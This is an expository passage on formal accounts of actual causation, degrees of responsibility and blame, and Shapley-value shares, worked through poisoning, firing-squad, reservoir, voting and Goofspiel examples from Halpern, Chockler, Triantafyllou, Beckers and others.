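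The assassin's act is a but-for cause, since the victim would have lived if the assassin had poisoned the water. Putting the antidote in the wine would not have saved the victim, because the assassin would then have poisoned the water. But if we hold fixed that the poison went into the wine, the antidote would have saved the victim had the bodyguard put it there. The bodyguard's choice is therefore a cause of the death under Halpern's 2015 definition, and also under the two older versions.

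The degrees of responsibility are no better. The m/k measure gives the assassin 1 and the bodyguard 1/2, because the bodyguard's case has one variable in the cause and one held fixed. Chockler and Halpern's original measure, which does not count variables held fixed, gives the bodyguard's choice 1.

Restricting contingencies to normal situations does not help. Since the assassin can see the antidote and wants the victim dead, poison and antidote would normally end up in different drinks. The victim survives only in tests where both are in the same drink, which is less normal than what happened. If we rule out such tests, the bodyguard is no longer a cause of the death, but neither is the assassin. As Triantafyllou and colleagues note, the death then has no cause at all under the restricted definition.

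### Two properties and a new definition

Triantafyllou and colleagues draw one requirement from each example.

- *Counterfactual eligibility*: an act can be part of a cause only if the agent who performed it has the same information state in the counterfactual situation as in the actual one.
- *Actual cause–witness minimality*: the cause and its contingency must be minimal together. No smaller selection of variables from the two may form a cause with a contingency of its own.

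The but-for test violates the first requirement because the assassin who left the water alone knew it was already poisoned, but in the counterfactual situation he would have found it clean. Halpern's definition violates the second requirement in the bodyguard's case because it needs the assassin's act as a contingency for the bodyguard's, although the assassin's act is a cause without any contingency. It can also violate the first requirement when it counts several acts by the same agent as parts of one cause.

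Their new definition of actual cause works in three steps:

1. Find a set of acts, and an alternative setting for each, that would have prevented the outcome. No smaller set may be enough. (For an act like the assassin's second, the setting can be what he actually did, when he would otherwise have reacted differently.)
2. For each act in the set, compare the agent's information state in the actual situation with the one she would have had under these settings.
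3. If the information state is the same, the act belongs to the cause. If it is different, the act belongs to the contingency.

In the first example, the set contains both of the assassin's chances to act. The first poisoning is the cause because his information state at that point is the same either way. His not acting at the second chance is the contingency because his information state there differs. In the second example, changing where the assassin puts the poison is enough to save the victim. The bodyguard's choice is not in any minimal set, so it is not a cause.

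The definition does not solve the older problem of the poisoned coffee, in which the assassin adds poison only because he has seen the bodyguard add an antidote. For the victim to die, the antidote has to be missing and the assassin has to add poison anyway. That situation changes the assassin's information state but not the bodyguard's, so the antidote is still a cause of the victim's survival under the definition.

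A rule that uses only the equations and the information states must treat the coffee case and the case of the repeat poisoner alike, because they have the same form. The repeat poisoner holds back at the second chance if and only if he acted at the first, and the victim dies if he acts at either. In the coffee case, the assassin holds back if and only if there is no antidote, and the victim lives if there is an antidote or the assassin holds back. Relabelling the values turns one set of equations into the other. To count the first poisoning as a cause of death but not the antidote as a cause of survival, a rule needs some further fact, such as who performed each act or what would have been normal. Triantafyllou and colleagues allow considerations of normality to be added to their definition.

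### A worse disposition and a lower score

The repeat poisoner's degree of responsibility depends on what he would have done later. If he would not have tried again, the first poisoning is a but-for cause by itself, so m = 1, k = 1 and his degree is 1. If he would have tried again, the contingency includes his not acting later, so k = 2 and his degree is 1/2. His greater determination to kill therefore halves his degree of responsibility, even though his conduct and its result are the same in both cases.

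This flaw comes from Halpern's later way of counting, in which an agent's readiness to try again lowers her degree of responsibility. Under the original measure, the first poisoning would have had degree 1 whatever the assassin's intentions.

Triantafyllou and colleagues remove the agent's own contingency acts from the denominator. If w is the number of variables in the contingency that the agent controls, her score for a given cause and contingency is

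$$\frac{m}{k-w}$$

The repeat poisoner then has 1/(2 − 1) = 1, the same as an assassin who would have given up.

They also replace the maximum with a weighted average over all pairs of a cause and a contingency, because the maximum doesn't reflect how many causes an agent takes part in. The weights can differ from agent to agent. With equal weights, two arsonists whose matches were both needed each average 1/2 instead of 1, because each scores 1 for one cause and 0 for the other. Putting all of an agent's weight on her highest-scoring pair gives the maximum again, so one can adopt the correction without the averaging.

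The reservoir case also tests the correction. In this framework only agents' acts can be causes, so the rain is part of the environment, and removing any two of the three releases would have kept the town dry. Suppose each agent would have released the same water whatever they had learned. The table gives the scores with the maximum retained.

| What the agents know | A, by m/k | A, corrected | B, by either |
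|---|---|---|---|
| Neither knows of any earlier release | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| On Tuesday A remembers Monday | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| A remembers, and B has read the water level | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, A's two releases form a cause together. In the second row, removing Monday's release changes what A remembers on Tuesday, so Tuesday's release moves to the contingency. Her uncorrected score then falls by half, to 1/2, only because she has a memory. An agent who remembers all her own acts can never have two of them in the same cause, so m never exceeds 1. Her corrected score for any cause she belongs to is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other people's acts that have to change. This is very close to putting all of her conduct into one variable.

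B's score in the last row is more troubling. His release alone does not decide the outcome, so any set that contains it must also contain one of A's releases. Removing A's release lowers the water level that B read, which changes his information state and moves his act to the contingency. He therefore gets 0 for releasing a third unit when he could see the reservoir filling up, but 1/2 for releasing it when he could not. The correction does not help, because his act is no longer part of any cause. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe an information state as the information that an agent uses in deciding, so a modeller could leave out a reading that B ignored. B would then get 1/2 for ignoring the reading and 0 for considering it and releasing the water anyway. This seems backwards, since people usually blame someone more for acting when they know the danger.

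The correction also applies only to an agent's own acts. Suppose the second chance belongs to an accomplice, who would have poisoned the water if he had found it clean. The first assassin's contingency then includes someone else's act, which still counts in the denominator, so his degree is 1/2 and the accomplice's is 0. An assassin can therefore still lower his degree by hiring someone else to make the second attempt, though not by planning to make it himself.

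A related question arises in English negligence cases when a defendant argues that an earlier failure made no difference because they would have failed again later and the injury would have happened anyway. In *Joyce v Merton, Sutton and Wandsworth Health Authority* (1996), Lord Justice Hobhouse said that a claimant can answer this argument by proving that continued proper care would have avoided the injury. The defendant therefore cannot use their own hypothetical second fault as a defence. This reasoning resembles the correction, although a court also needs a standard of proper care to decide what the defendant should have done later.

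Definitions based on what an agent had the power to do avoid the problem more directly. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) defines an agent as responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the path to it, she had a strategy that would have prevented it. The repeat poisoner had such a strategy at the start, which was never to poison the water, so he is responsible whether or not he would have followed it. The bodyguard had none, because the assassin could respond to either choice. Both results are right, but the definition does not measure degrees of responsibility, so it cannot replace a graded measure.

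### How often the definitions disagree

Because an unusual counterexample may not matter much in practice, Triantafyllou and colleagues used a team version of the card game Goofspiel to find out how often the older definitions violate the two properties. Four players, in two teams of two, each start with cards numbered 1 to N, and there is a shuffled deck of prizes with the same numbers. In each round the top prize is turned face up, everyone plays a card at the same time, and the team whose two cards have the higher total takes the prize. The team with more points after N rounds wins.

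The researchers treated one team as the agents, Ag0 and Ag1, and the other as part of the environment. Ag0 tries to play the card that matches the prize, while Ag1 plays its highest card for a valuable prize and its lowest for others. The opponents choose partly at random. A player's information state contains its remaining cards, the current prize and whether its team is winning. For each N from 4 to 8, the researchers took 50 games that the agents lost or drew and searched through the cards the agents could have played instead. They limited the search to causes and contingencies with at most four acts in total.

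One five-card game shows how much the choice of measure can matter. The prizes came up in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, all four players matched every prize, and the game ended 0–0. Under the new definition, the failure to win has nine causes, and there are 19 combinations of a cause, alternative plays and a contingency. Ag0 could have won the game for the team by playing a 1 or a 2 instead of the 5 in the first round, with no other change, so its m/k score is 1. Ag1 could also have changed the result by playing a low card in the first round, but only if somebody's later play changed too, so its score is 1/2.

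In most of those combinations, the later play is also Ag1's. The correction removes that play from the denominator, which raises Ag1's highest score to 1. Averaging the corrected scores over all 19 combinations with equal weights gives about 0.32 for Ag0 and about 0.61 for Ag1. The ranking reverses, mainly because Ag1 had more ways to rescue the game.

Violations were common in the larger sample. With six cards, the agents make 12 plays between them. In at least half of the games, Halpern's definition included two or more of these plays in a cause when they belonged in the contingency, and the but-for test wrongly included three or more. In most games, Halpern's definition also produced at least four causes that failed the minimality requirement. Most games had at least 13 causes in total. Requiring each cause's contingency to be as small as possible removed many of these failures, but not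 all.

Correcting the violations changed the two agents' degrees of responsibility by a combined total of up to 50 to 112 per cent in a single game, depending on the scoring method. These figures are maximums, so they do not show what happens in a typical game. The m/k score was the most sensitive to violations of counterfactual eligibility, because moving a player's later acts to the contingency lowers m and leaves k unchanged. It was the least sensitive to violations of minimality, which changed it in only one of the 250 games. The measure takes the maximum score, and an unnecessary contingency makes k larger, so that combination usually does not affect the result.

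The experiment shows how much the definitions differ in Goofspiel, but the argument for the properties themselves depends on the two stories about poison. Violations may also be unusually common in Goofspiel. A player who plays a different card in an early round has a different hand in the next one, so earlier acts almost always change later information states. Violations might be rarer where agents' earlier choices have less effect on those states.

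### Computing the scores in longer games

The researchers found the causes in these games by trying every combination, which quickly becomes impractical as games get longer. The difficulty depends partly on how the acts depend on one another. Alechina and colleagues show that computing the degree of responsibility takes polynomial time for team plans in which each task can be enabled by only one set of earlier tasks. If a task can be enabled in alternative ways, even deciding whether an act's degree reaches a given level is NP-complete.

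In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) estimate the scores with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more time on branches that have given good results so far. The search picks a time, then an agent, then an act that differs from what the agent would have done given the changes already made. It can stop there or add a change at a later time. The program then replays the game with each complete set of changes to check whether the outcome is different.

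If a set of changes prevents the outcome, any larger sets that contain it cannot be minimal, so the program skips them. If it has already explored some of them, it also erases their influence on the rest of the search. It favours branches with high m/k scores, concentrating on each agent in turn, and branches where the losing team came closer to winning.

Triantafyllou and Radanovic tested the method on team Goofspiel and on team versions of Euchre and Spades, again with at most four acts in a cause and its contingency. With ten cards per player, the search always found the exact scores within 420,000 simulated steps in Euchre and 350,000 in Spades. Trying every combination for a single game could take more than 10 billion steps in Euchre and 6.2 billion in Spades. In Goofspiel with 13 cards, where finding the exact scores required too much computation, 96 per cent of runs reached lower bounds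 that the researchers had established another way.

The program uses the uncorrected m/k score, so it would still give 1/2 to the assassin who was ready to try again. In principle, one could use the corrected score instead, since the program already records which agent performed each act.

A faster search cannot make up for missing information about the context, meaning the random factors at work in a game. In real cases nobody knows these factors exactly, so nobody can be sure how the game would have gone after a different play. For each observed game, Triantafyllou and Radanovic sampled ten contexts that fitted it, computed the scores in each and averaged them. The averages were within 0.25 of the exact scores in more than three quarters of the runs. In many games, however, the average was still wrong even when the search found the exact scores in most of the sampled contexts, because there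 was too little information in the observed game to determine what would have happened otherwise.

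## Blame as expected responsibility

Triantafyllou and Radanovic averaged their scores over several contexts because nobody knew which one was real. Someone about to act faces the same uncertainty. Chockler and Halpern define her *degree of blame* as the degree of responsibility she should expect her act to have, averaged over the situations she considers possible and weighted by the probability she gives to each. These situations and probabilities make up her *epistemic state*.

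A situation consists of a causal model and a context, because an agent can be unsure about either. A doctor may not know whether a patient has high blood pressure, which is part of the context, or what a drug does to people with that condition, which is part of the model's equations.

### The formula

The degree of blame for an act X = x and an outcome φ is

$$\sum_{(M,u)} \Pr(M,u)\times dr(M_{X\leftarrow x},u)$$

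Here Pr(M, u) is the probability the agent assigns to the situation (M, u) before she acts, and dr is the act's degree of responsibility for φ in that situation once she has performed it. A situation in which the act would not be a cause of the outcome adds nothing to the sum.

Suzy, for example, considers four situations equally likely before she throws her rock. Billy may already have broken the bottle, he may throw so hard that both rocks hit it together, her rock may arrive before his, or he may not throw at all. Her degrees of responsibility in these situations are 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, respectively, so her degree of blame is their average, 5/8. If the modeller rules out the setting in which Billy's perfectly aimed rock misses, her degree of responsibility when her rock arrives first and her degree of blame both fall to 1/2.

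Treating the act as already performed can change the result. Halpern describes someone who considers three situations equally likely: lightning struck and nobody dropped a match, both happened and either was enough to start the fire, or both happened and the fire needed both. The match's degree of responsibility in these situations is 0, 1/2 and 1, which averages 1/2. Halpern calls this average the degree of blame, but it suits an investigator who does not yet know whether the arsonist dropped a match. By the formula, the arsonist's own blame for dropping one is higher, because every situation then includes a dropped match. In the first situation, lightning would still have started the fire alone, so the match's degree rises from 0 to 1/2 and his blame is (1/2 + 1/2 + 1)/3 = 2/3.

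### Ten marksmen and one live bullet

Blame and responsibility come apart most clearly in an example that Chockler and Halpern credit to Tim Williamson. Ten excellent marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle held a live bullet and the other nine held blanks, but none of the marksmen knew which was which. The man with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. If each thought he had a one in ten chance of holding the live bullet, the degree of blame for each is

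$$\tfrac{1}{10}\times 1+\tfrac{9}{10}\times 0=\tfrac{1}{10}$$

A marksman's degree of blame depends on what he believes, even if he is wrong. If he is certain that he has the live bullet but has a blank, he gets blame 1 and responsibility 0. If he is certain that he has a blank and kills the prisoner, he gets blame 0 and responsibility 1. Halpern concludes that the degree of blame is subjective. The ten degrees of blame add up to 1 only because the probabilities that the marksmen assign to having the live bullet add up to 1. If all ten were sure of having the live bullet, the total would be 10.

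### Which beliefs count

Chockler and Halpern return to the doctor whose drug killed a patient with high blood pressure, and consider three epistemic states he might have.

- *What he believed before acting.* He did not know that the drug could harm anyone, so no situation he considered possible contained a model in which it kills. His degree of blame is 0.
- *What he should have believed.* A lawyer could argue that the side effect was well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure. Relative to what he would then have known, his degree of blame is high.
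- *What he believes afterwards.* The death makes it more likely, in his own view, that the drug was dangerous. His degree of blame is therefore probably higher than it was before he prescribed it.

According to Chockler and Halpern, who cite Hart and Honoré, different legal theories have treated each of these states as relevant. The formula works with any of them. Halpern suggests using earlier beliefs when someone is deciding whether to act, and later beliefs when she considers her blame given what has happened.

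However, blame based on a later epistemic state no longer reflects what the agent knew when acting, which is what made blame different from responsibility. Once the marksmen learn who had the live bullet, each man's degree of blame equals his degree of responsibility. The doctor's blame also rises after the death, although the death doesn't change what he knew when he wrote the prescription. The later figure seems better for estimating what the act caused than for judging the person who chose it.

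The beliefs an agent should have had are harder to specify. Suppose three in ten of the doctor's patients have high blood pressure, and the drug kills all of them and nobody else. If he only had to read the literature, his degree of blame is 0.3. If he also had to measure this patient's blood pressure, it is 1. Choosing between these figures requires a standard of care that the formula does not supply. Without one, carelessness would be an excuse. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of a drunk driver who believed it was perfectly safe to drive. People still blame him because they do not consider that belief acceptable.

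If a child pokes at a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father, Chockler and Halpern give the child degree of responsibility 1 but say that his degree of blame may well be 0. Presumably nobody thinks that a small child should have known better.

### Monday's release

In the reservoir example, suppose that on Monday Agent A thinks there is a 1/2 chance that B will release a unit and an independent 1/4 chance of rain. She is sure that she will release another unit on Tuesday. The town floods if the reservoir holds at least three units on Friday.

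| B releases | Rain | Probability | Units on Friday | Degree of Monday's release | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/16 |
| Yes | No | 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 | 3 | 1 | 6/16 |
| No | Yes | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 | 3 | 1 | 2/16 |
| No | No | 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 9/16, which is A's degree of blame for Monday's release. This is slightly more than the release's actual degree of responsibility, 1/2, because A thought it unlikely that all four units would arrive.

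If A hears on Friday only that the town has flooded, she can rule out the last row. The other three rows had a combined probability of 5/8, so her blame rises to (9/16)/(5/8) = 9/10. If she then learns that B's release and the rain both occurred, only the first row is left and her blame drops to 1/2. Suppose instead that she should have checked a weather forecast, which gave rain a probability of 3/4. Exactly one of the two other units would then arrive with probability 1/2, and both with probability 3/8. By that standard her blame is 1/2 + 3/8 × 1/2 = 11/16.

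### Forecasting one's own conduct

Now suppose that on Monday A thinks she is only as likely as not to release water on Tuesday. If she doesn't, the town floods only if both B's release and the rain come, which has probability 1/8. The reservoir then holds three units and Monday's release is critical, so this possibility by itself gives blame of 1/8 × 1 = 1/8. Averaging the two possibilities gives

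$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{9}{16}+\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{8}=\tfrac{11}{32}$$

If p is the probability she assigns to her own release on Tuesday, her blame for Monday is (2 + 7p)/16. It ranges from 1/8 if she is sure she will stop to 9/16 if she is sure she will continue.

A good reason to let this forecast count is that blame is meant to reflect the danger the agent saw, and one unit of water is more dangerous if another is likely to follow, whoever releases it. An agent who honestly expected to stop after Monday thought a flood much less likely than an agent who planned to continue did.

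But A controls whether she releases water on Tuesday, whereas she doesn't control the rain. If two agents both release water on both days, but one planned to and the other was sure she would stop, the planner's blame for Monday's release is 9/16 and the other's is 1/8. Both have blame of 9/16 for Tuesday's release, since by then each knows that the first unit is in the reservoir. A person who repeatedly promises herself to stop would keep getting low blame for her first act. Judging her by what she should have believed partly solves this problem, because someone who has released water every Tuesday for a year should expect to do it again.

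A stronger objection is that A's forecast of her own later releases can also reduce her blame. Suppose A is certain that B will release a unit and that it will rain. Monday's release is then critical if she stops, but has degree 1/2 if she continues, which she does with probability p, so Monday's blame is 1 − p/2. If she is certain to continue, her blame for the first unit is halved. The assassin who was ready to try again had the same advantage under the uncorrected m/k score.

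Even finding out what a person would have expected of herself may be difficult. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) discuss a theory by Vallentyne that includes the probability of an agent's disposition to act, which they say seems hard to determine. They say their framework can accommodate agents who perform sequences of acts according to a strategy, but they work with a single act. Friedenberg and Halpern likewise allow one act per agent and leave sequences for future work.

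One alternative is to assess the whole strategy. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) defines an agent as responsible for an outcome if it happened under her strategy and another strategy would have avoided it given the same behaviour of the environment. The paper distinguishes this from responsibility anticipation, the responsibility an agent could incur by making a choice. At the reservoir, releasing water on both days leads to a flood with probability 5/8. Releasing none keeps the town dry whatever B and the weather do, so the strategy of releasing on both days is critical whenever there is a flood, and its degree of blame is 5/8. Releasing water only on Monday has a degree of blame of 1/8.

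This means A no longer has to forecast her own choices, but Monday no longer gets a separate score. A reasonable compromise is to use the forecast for later conduct that she could not easily control, such as a lapse of memory, and to assess deliberate later acts together with the plan they belong to. The two kinds of conduct may be hard to tell apart in practice.

### Blame as a change in probability

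Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use an epistemic state too, but they measure *blameworthiness* without the degree of responsibility. They compare the probability of the outcome if the agent performs her act, a, with its probability if she performs some alternative, a′. The difference, or 0 if the act makes the outcome less likely, is

$$\delta=\max\bigl(0,\;\Pr(\varphi\mid a)-\Pr(\varphi\mid a')\bigr)$$

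The probabilities are for what would happen if an intervention set the agent's act. In one example, six people die if an agent leaves a lever alone. If he pulls it, five still die and the sixth dies with probability 0.2. The agent who leaves the lever alone has blameworthiness 0 for the five deaths and, if pulling it would not burden him, 0.8 for the sixth.

The second part of their definition reduces blameworthiness if the alternative would have been costly. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's inaction raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, yet people do not usually blame him. If c is the expected cost of an act to the agent, the blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is

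$$\delta\times\frac{N-\max(c(a')-c(a),\,0)}{N}$$

and the agent's overall blameworthiness is the largest value for any alternative. The number N must be greater than the cost of every available act. The larger it is, the less costs matter, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the choice is somewhat subjective.

Without costs, A's blameworthiness for Monday's release is the amount by which it raises the probability of a flood. If she is sure about Tuesday, the town floods after her release when at least one of B's release and the rain comes, which has probability 1 − 1/2 × 3/4 = 5/8. Without her release, both would have to come, which has probability 1/8. Her blameworthiness is therefore 5/8 − 1/8 = 1/2.

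Now suppose storing the water on Monday would have cost her 20 units of money, while releasing it was free. With N = 100, her blameworthiness is 1/2 × 80/100 = 0.4. With N = 25, it is 1/2 × 5/25 = 0.1. The modeller's choice of N, which reflects how far they think cost excuses the release, therefore affects the result more here than the choice between the two measures of blame.

That difference, 9/16 − 1/2 = 1/16, comes entirely from the situation in which all four units arrive. This situation has probability 1/8, and Monday's release has degree of responsibility 1/2 in it, so the situation adds 1/16 to expected responsibility. It adds nothing to the change in probability, because the town would have flooded without the release. In the two situations with exactly three units, the release is critical and the two measures agree.

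More generally, if an act can only help to bring about an outcome, it raises the outcome's probability by the probability that the act is critical. Expected responsibility includes this probability and adds partial credit for situations with a surplus. If A thinks Tuesday's release is only half likely, blameworthiness is 5/16 and the degree of blame is 11/32, so the gap shrinks to 1/32.

If the forecast puts the probability of rain at 3/4 instead of 1/4, the flood has probability 7/8 with Monday's release and 3/8 without it. Blameworthiness is still 1/2, even though A is now releasing water into a reservoir that she has good reason to think will overflow. Her degree of blame rises from 9/16 to 11/16, but all of the increase comes from the situation with four units. Whether that increase should count depends on one's view of how overdetermination affects responsibility.

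### When the outcome was certain anyway

The disagreement is greatest when the agent is sure the outcome will happen whatever she does. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which Jones poisons Smith. Unknown to Jones, a man called Black was watching and would have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith if Jones had not poisoned him. The poisoning is a cause of Smith's death because, if we hold fixed that Black did not intervene, Smith would have lived if Jones had not poisoned him. Jones is also blameworthy, because he thought Smith's life depended on him.

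But if Jones had been certain that Black would succeed, his blameworthiness would be 0, even though he intended to kill Smith and did. His degree of blame would be 1 on Chockler and Halpern's original measure. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept the score of 0. They compare Jones to someone who votes for a candidate the army will install whatever the result, and say that nobody can be certain of such a thing in realistic cases. Even a little uncertainty makes blameworthiness positive.

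Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, argues that judging responsibility by an agent's effect on the probability of the outcome has an unacceptable consequence. Suppose a highly trained firing squad has ten members, every rifle is loaded, and each man knows that the others will shoot. No single marksman affects the probability of death, so by this standard nobody is responsible. Adding some uncertainty changes little. If each of the other nine would independently miss one time in a hundred, a marksman's blameworthiness is only 10<sup>−18</sup>.

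Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner themselves find it "somewhat disconcerting" that fishermen who destroy a shared fish stock can each have very little blameworthiness because each expects the rest to overfish. They suggest assessing the group first and then dividing its blame among the members.

### Beckers's two conditions

Beckers keeps the assessment of individuals and changes the definition. He assumes that the agent controls her act, and holds her responsible for an outcome if two conditions are met:

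1. The act actually caused the outcome.
2. She believed that some alternative would have made the outcome less likely, or that it would have left the outcome equally likely while making it less likely that she caused it.

When every rifle in the firing squad is loaded, each member is responsible, because he could have avoided causing the prisoner's death by refusing to shoot, even though the prisoner would still have died.

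The order of priority in the second condition comes from an objection to the philosophers Braham and van Hees, who hold an agent responsible if her act caused the outcome and she failed to minimise the probability of causing it. Beckers describes a bomb with three detonators and two switches, each controlled by a different assassin. The bomb explodes if either switch is on. One detonator works whenever the first switch is on, another only when the first alone is on, and the third only when the second alone is on. The second assassin thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the first switch will be on. He turns on his own switch, which makes the explosion certain.

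The second assassin guarantees the explosion by turning his switch on, but he has only a 0.4 chance of causing it. This is because, if the first switch is also on, a detonator that does not depend on his switch sets off the bomb. Had he left his switch off, he would have had a 0.6 chance of being a cause, because the first switch, if on, would have triggered another detonator that works only when the second switch is off. Beckers takes this to show that the probability of the outcome should take priority over the probability of causing it.

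He also rejects Braham and van Hees's definition of a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). A set of actual events is sufficient if it guarantees the effect whatever values the other variables take, and an event is a direct cause if the set would no longer be sufficient without it. For example, the releases on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday together guarantee a flood, but Tuesday's and Wednesday's alone would not, so Monday's is a direct cause. Pre-emption, such as when one assassin's bullet arrives before another's, requires applying the test step by step along the causal chain.

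Chains create a new problem. If the faster assassin holds his fire and the slower one kills the victim, the faster assassin's failure to shoot is the first link in a chain leading to the death. Beckers's counterfactual version, CNESS, therefore also requires an alternative to the act that would not have caused the outcome along the same path or part of it. The failure to shoot does not meet this requirement, because shooting would have killed the victim along part of that path.

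Beckers prefers CNESS to Halpern's 2015 definition because of two further cases. The first changes the case where A loads B's gun but C kills the prisoner, so that C shoots only because B does not. Under Halpern's definition, A's loading the gun then becomes part of a cause, although B still never fires it. In the second case, from Rosenberg and Glymour, a gang obediently joins its leader in shooting a victim, when any one shot would have been enough. The death depends on the leader alone, because the others would not have fired without him, so Halpern's definition makes him the only cause. Rosenberg and Glymour call this "a morally intolerable result". These objections are less of a problem for Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account of blameworthiness, which does not mention causes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also say that another counterfactual definition of cause could replace Halpern's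 in their framework.

### A degree for Beckers's definition

To turn his definition into a measure, Beckers takes the alternatives that make the outcome least likely and, among these, one that gives the agent the smallest chance of causing it. If she is responsible at all, her degree is

$$\Delta_{\text{outcome}}+\alpha\times\max(0,\;\Delta_{\text{cause}})$$

where Δ<sub>outcome</sub> is how much her act raised the probability of the outcome compared with that alternative, and Δ<sub>cause</sub> is how much it raised the probability that she would cause it. The weight α sets the importance of causing the outcome. Beckers does not fix its value.

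When Tuesday's release is certain, Monday's release raises the probability of a flood by 1/2. Monday's release would be a cause in every situation where the town floods, so it raises the probability that A causes the flood from 0 to 5/8. Her degree is 1/2 + 5α/8, which exceeds 1 if α is greater than 4/5.

| Case | Degree of responsibility | Degree of blame | Blameworthiness, no costs | Beckers's degree |
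|---|---|---|---|---|
| One live bullet, the man who has it | 1 | 1/10 | 1/10 | (1 + α)/10 |
| One live bullet, each of the others | 0 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 0 |
| Ten live bullets that hit together | 1/10 | 1/10 | 0 | α |
| Monday's release | 1/2 | 9/16 | 1/2 | 1/2 + 5α/8 |

Chockler and Halpern assign the same degree of blame to a man who probably fired a blank as to one who certainly fired a lethal shot alongside nine others. Beckers's measure gives these two men different values, but it also gives one of ten men a different value from the rest when all ten made the same choice with the same beliefs and only he happened to have the live bullet. Beckers intends this result because he is defining responsibility for what an act brought about.

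His second condition still allows an odd excuse. Suppose a lone executioner kills with probability 0.98 and knows that a more accurate executioner, who kills with probability 0.99, will replace him if he refuses. Refusing would make the prisoner's death more likely, so neither part of the condition holds, and he is not responsible even if his bullet kills the prisoner. If the two were equally accurate, he would be responsible.

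## Shapley shares: averaging over the orders in which causes could be added

A town that wants to split a repair bill needs shares that add up to the full amount, and none of the measures described so far provides them. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group gains by working together, and researchers have since applied it to harm.

### From sets of players to shares

A *player* is any unit that receives a share, such as an act, a person or the rain. The *characteristic function* v assigns to each set of players the amount of the outcome that set would produce without the others. A flood either happens or doesn't, so v is 1 for a set that would flood the town and 0 for a set that wouldn't. The empty set has value 0.

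Now let the players join one at a time. A player's *marginal contribution* is the amount by which v rises when that player joins. The *Shapley value* is the average of a player's marginal contributions over all the orders in which the players could join. With n players there are n! orders, so

$$Sh(i)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\bigl[v(P\cup\{i\})-v(P)\bigr]$$

where P is the set of players who join before i in the order in question.

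In the reservoir case, the players are the four events. Whichever event joins third causes the flood. Each event comes third in 6 of the 24 orders, so each gets a share of 6/24 = 1/4, and Agent A's two releases together get 1/2.

The Shapley value averages over every order in which the releases could be added, whatever order they actually happened in. B's release on Wednesday brought the third unit, so a rule based only on calendar order would assign B responsibility for the whole flood. Averaging removes A's advantage from having gone first. But it isn't obvious why orders that never happened should matter. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes the value as an "a priori evaluation of the prospects of a player". Someone about to enter a negotiation doesn't know who will join when, so an average is a sensible forecast. After a flood everybody knows the order, so the average needs some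 other justification.

The characteristic function can also be based on prevention. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) gives a set of players the value 1 if its members could have prevented the outcome and 0 if they couldn't. At the reservoir, the absence of any two events would have kept the town dry, so the second player in each order is now the one who prevents the flood, and each event again gets 1/4. The two versions always agree if nobody reacts to what the others do, because the player whose addition completes the flood in one order is also the player whose removal prevents it in the reverse order.

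Whether a set of players could have prevented an outcome depends partly on what they know. With the ten marksmen and one live bullet, nobody knew who had the bullet, so only all ten together could have made sure that the prisoner lived, and each gets 1/10. If the calculation instead uses who actually had the bullet, that marksman gets 1 and the others get 0. Baier and colleagues report both sets of numbers, which match the degrees of blame and responsibility in the last section. They also point out that everyone gets 0 if the players could not have prevented the outcome even by all acting together.

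### One voter and a hundred voters

Chockler and Halpern's measure gives a degree of responsibility of 1 to the only voter in a 1–0 election and to each of the winner's hundred voters in a 100–99 election. Chockler and Halpern were not quite happy with this, since a voter in the larger election may well object that ninety-nine other people chose the same candidate. They mention that Halpern was working with the economist Itzhak Gilboa on a definition that would use the Shapley value to distinguish the two cases.

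The players are the people who voted for the winner, and the opposing votes are held fixed. In the 1–0 election, the only player gets a share of 1. In the 100–99 election, the candidate wins only when the last of the hundred voters joins. Each voter comes last in 1/100 of the orders, so each gets a share of 1/100.

If an outcome requires q of n identical contributions, the qth contributor to be added always makes the difference. Each contributor is equally likely to be qth, so each gets a share of 1/n.

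| Case | Present (n) | Needed (q) | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100–99 vote | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1/100 |
| 6–5 vote | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 11–0 vote | 11 | 6 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| Reservoir | 4 | 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The degree of responsibility depends only on the surplus, n − q, while the Shapley value depends only on n. The Shapley value does fall between the 6–5 vote and the landslide, but only because more people voted for the winner. It pays no attention to the five spare votes, and for the same reason two killers get half each whether or not both were necessary. (For an election that a candidate loses by 7 votes to 4, Baier and colleagues' definition gives each of the seven 1/7. Their paper prints 1/4, which seems to be a slip.)

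When the contributions differ, the average can separate causes that Chockler and Halpern's measure rates equally. In an example from Baier and colleagues, a prisoner dies if one guard loads a gun and a second guard shoots it, or if a third guard shoots another gun that is already loaded. Suppose all three do their part regardless of the others. Each guard becomes critical after one change, so each has degree of responsibility 1/2. But the third guard can kill the prisoner alone, while the first two can only do it together. The third guard makes the difference in four of the six orders and gets 2/3, and the other two get 1/6 each.

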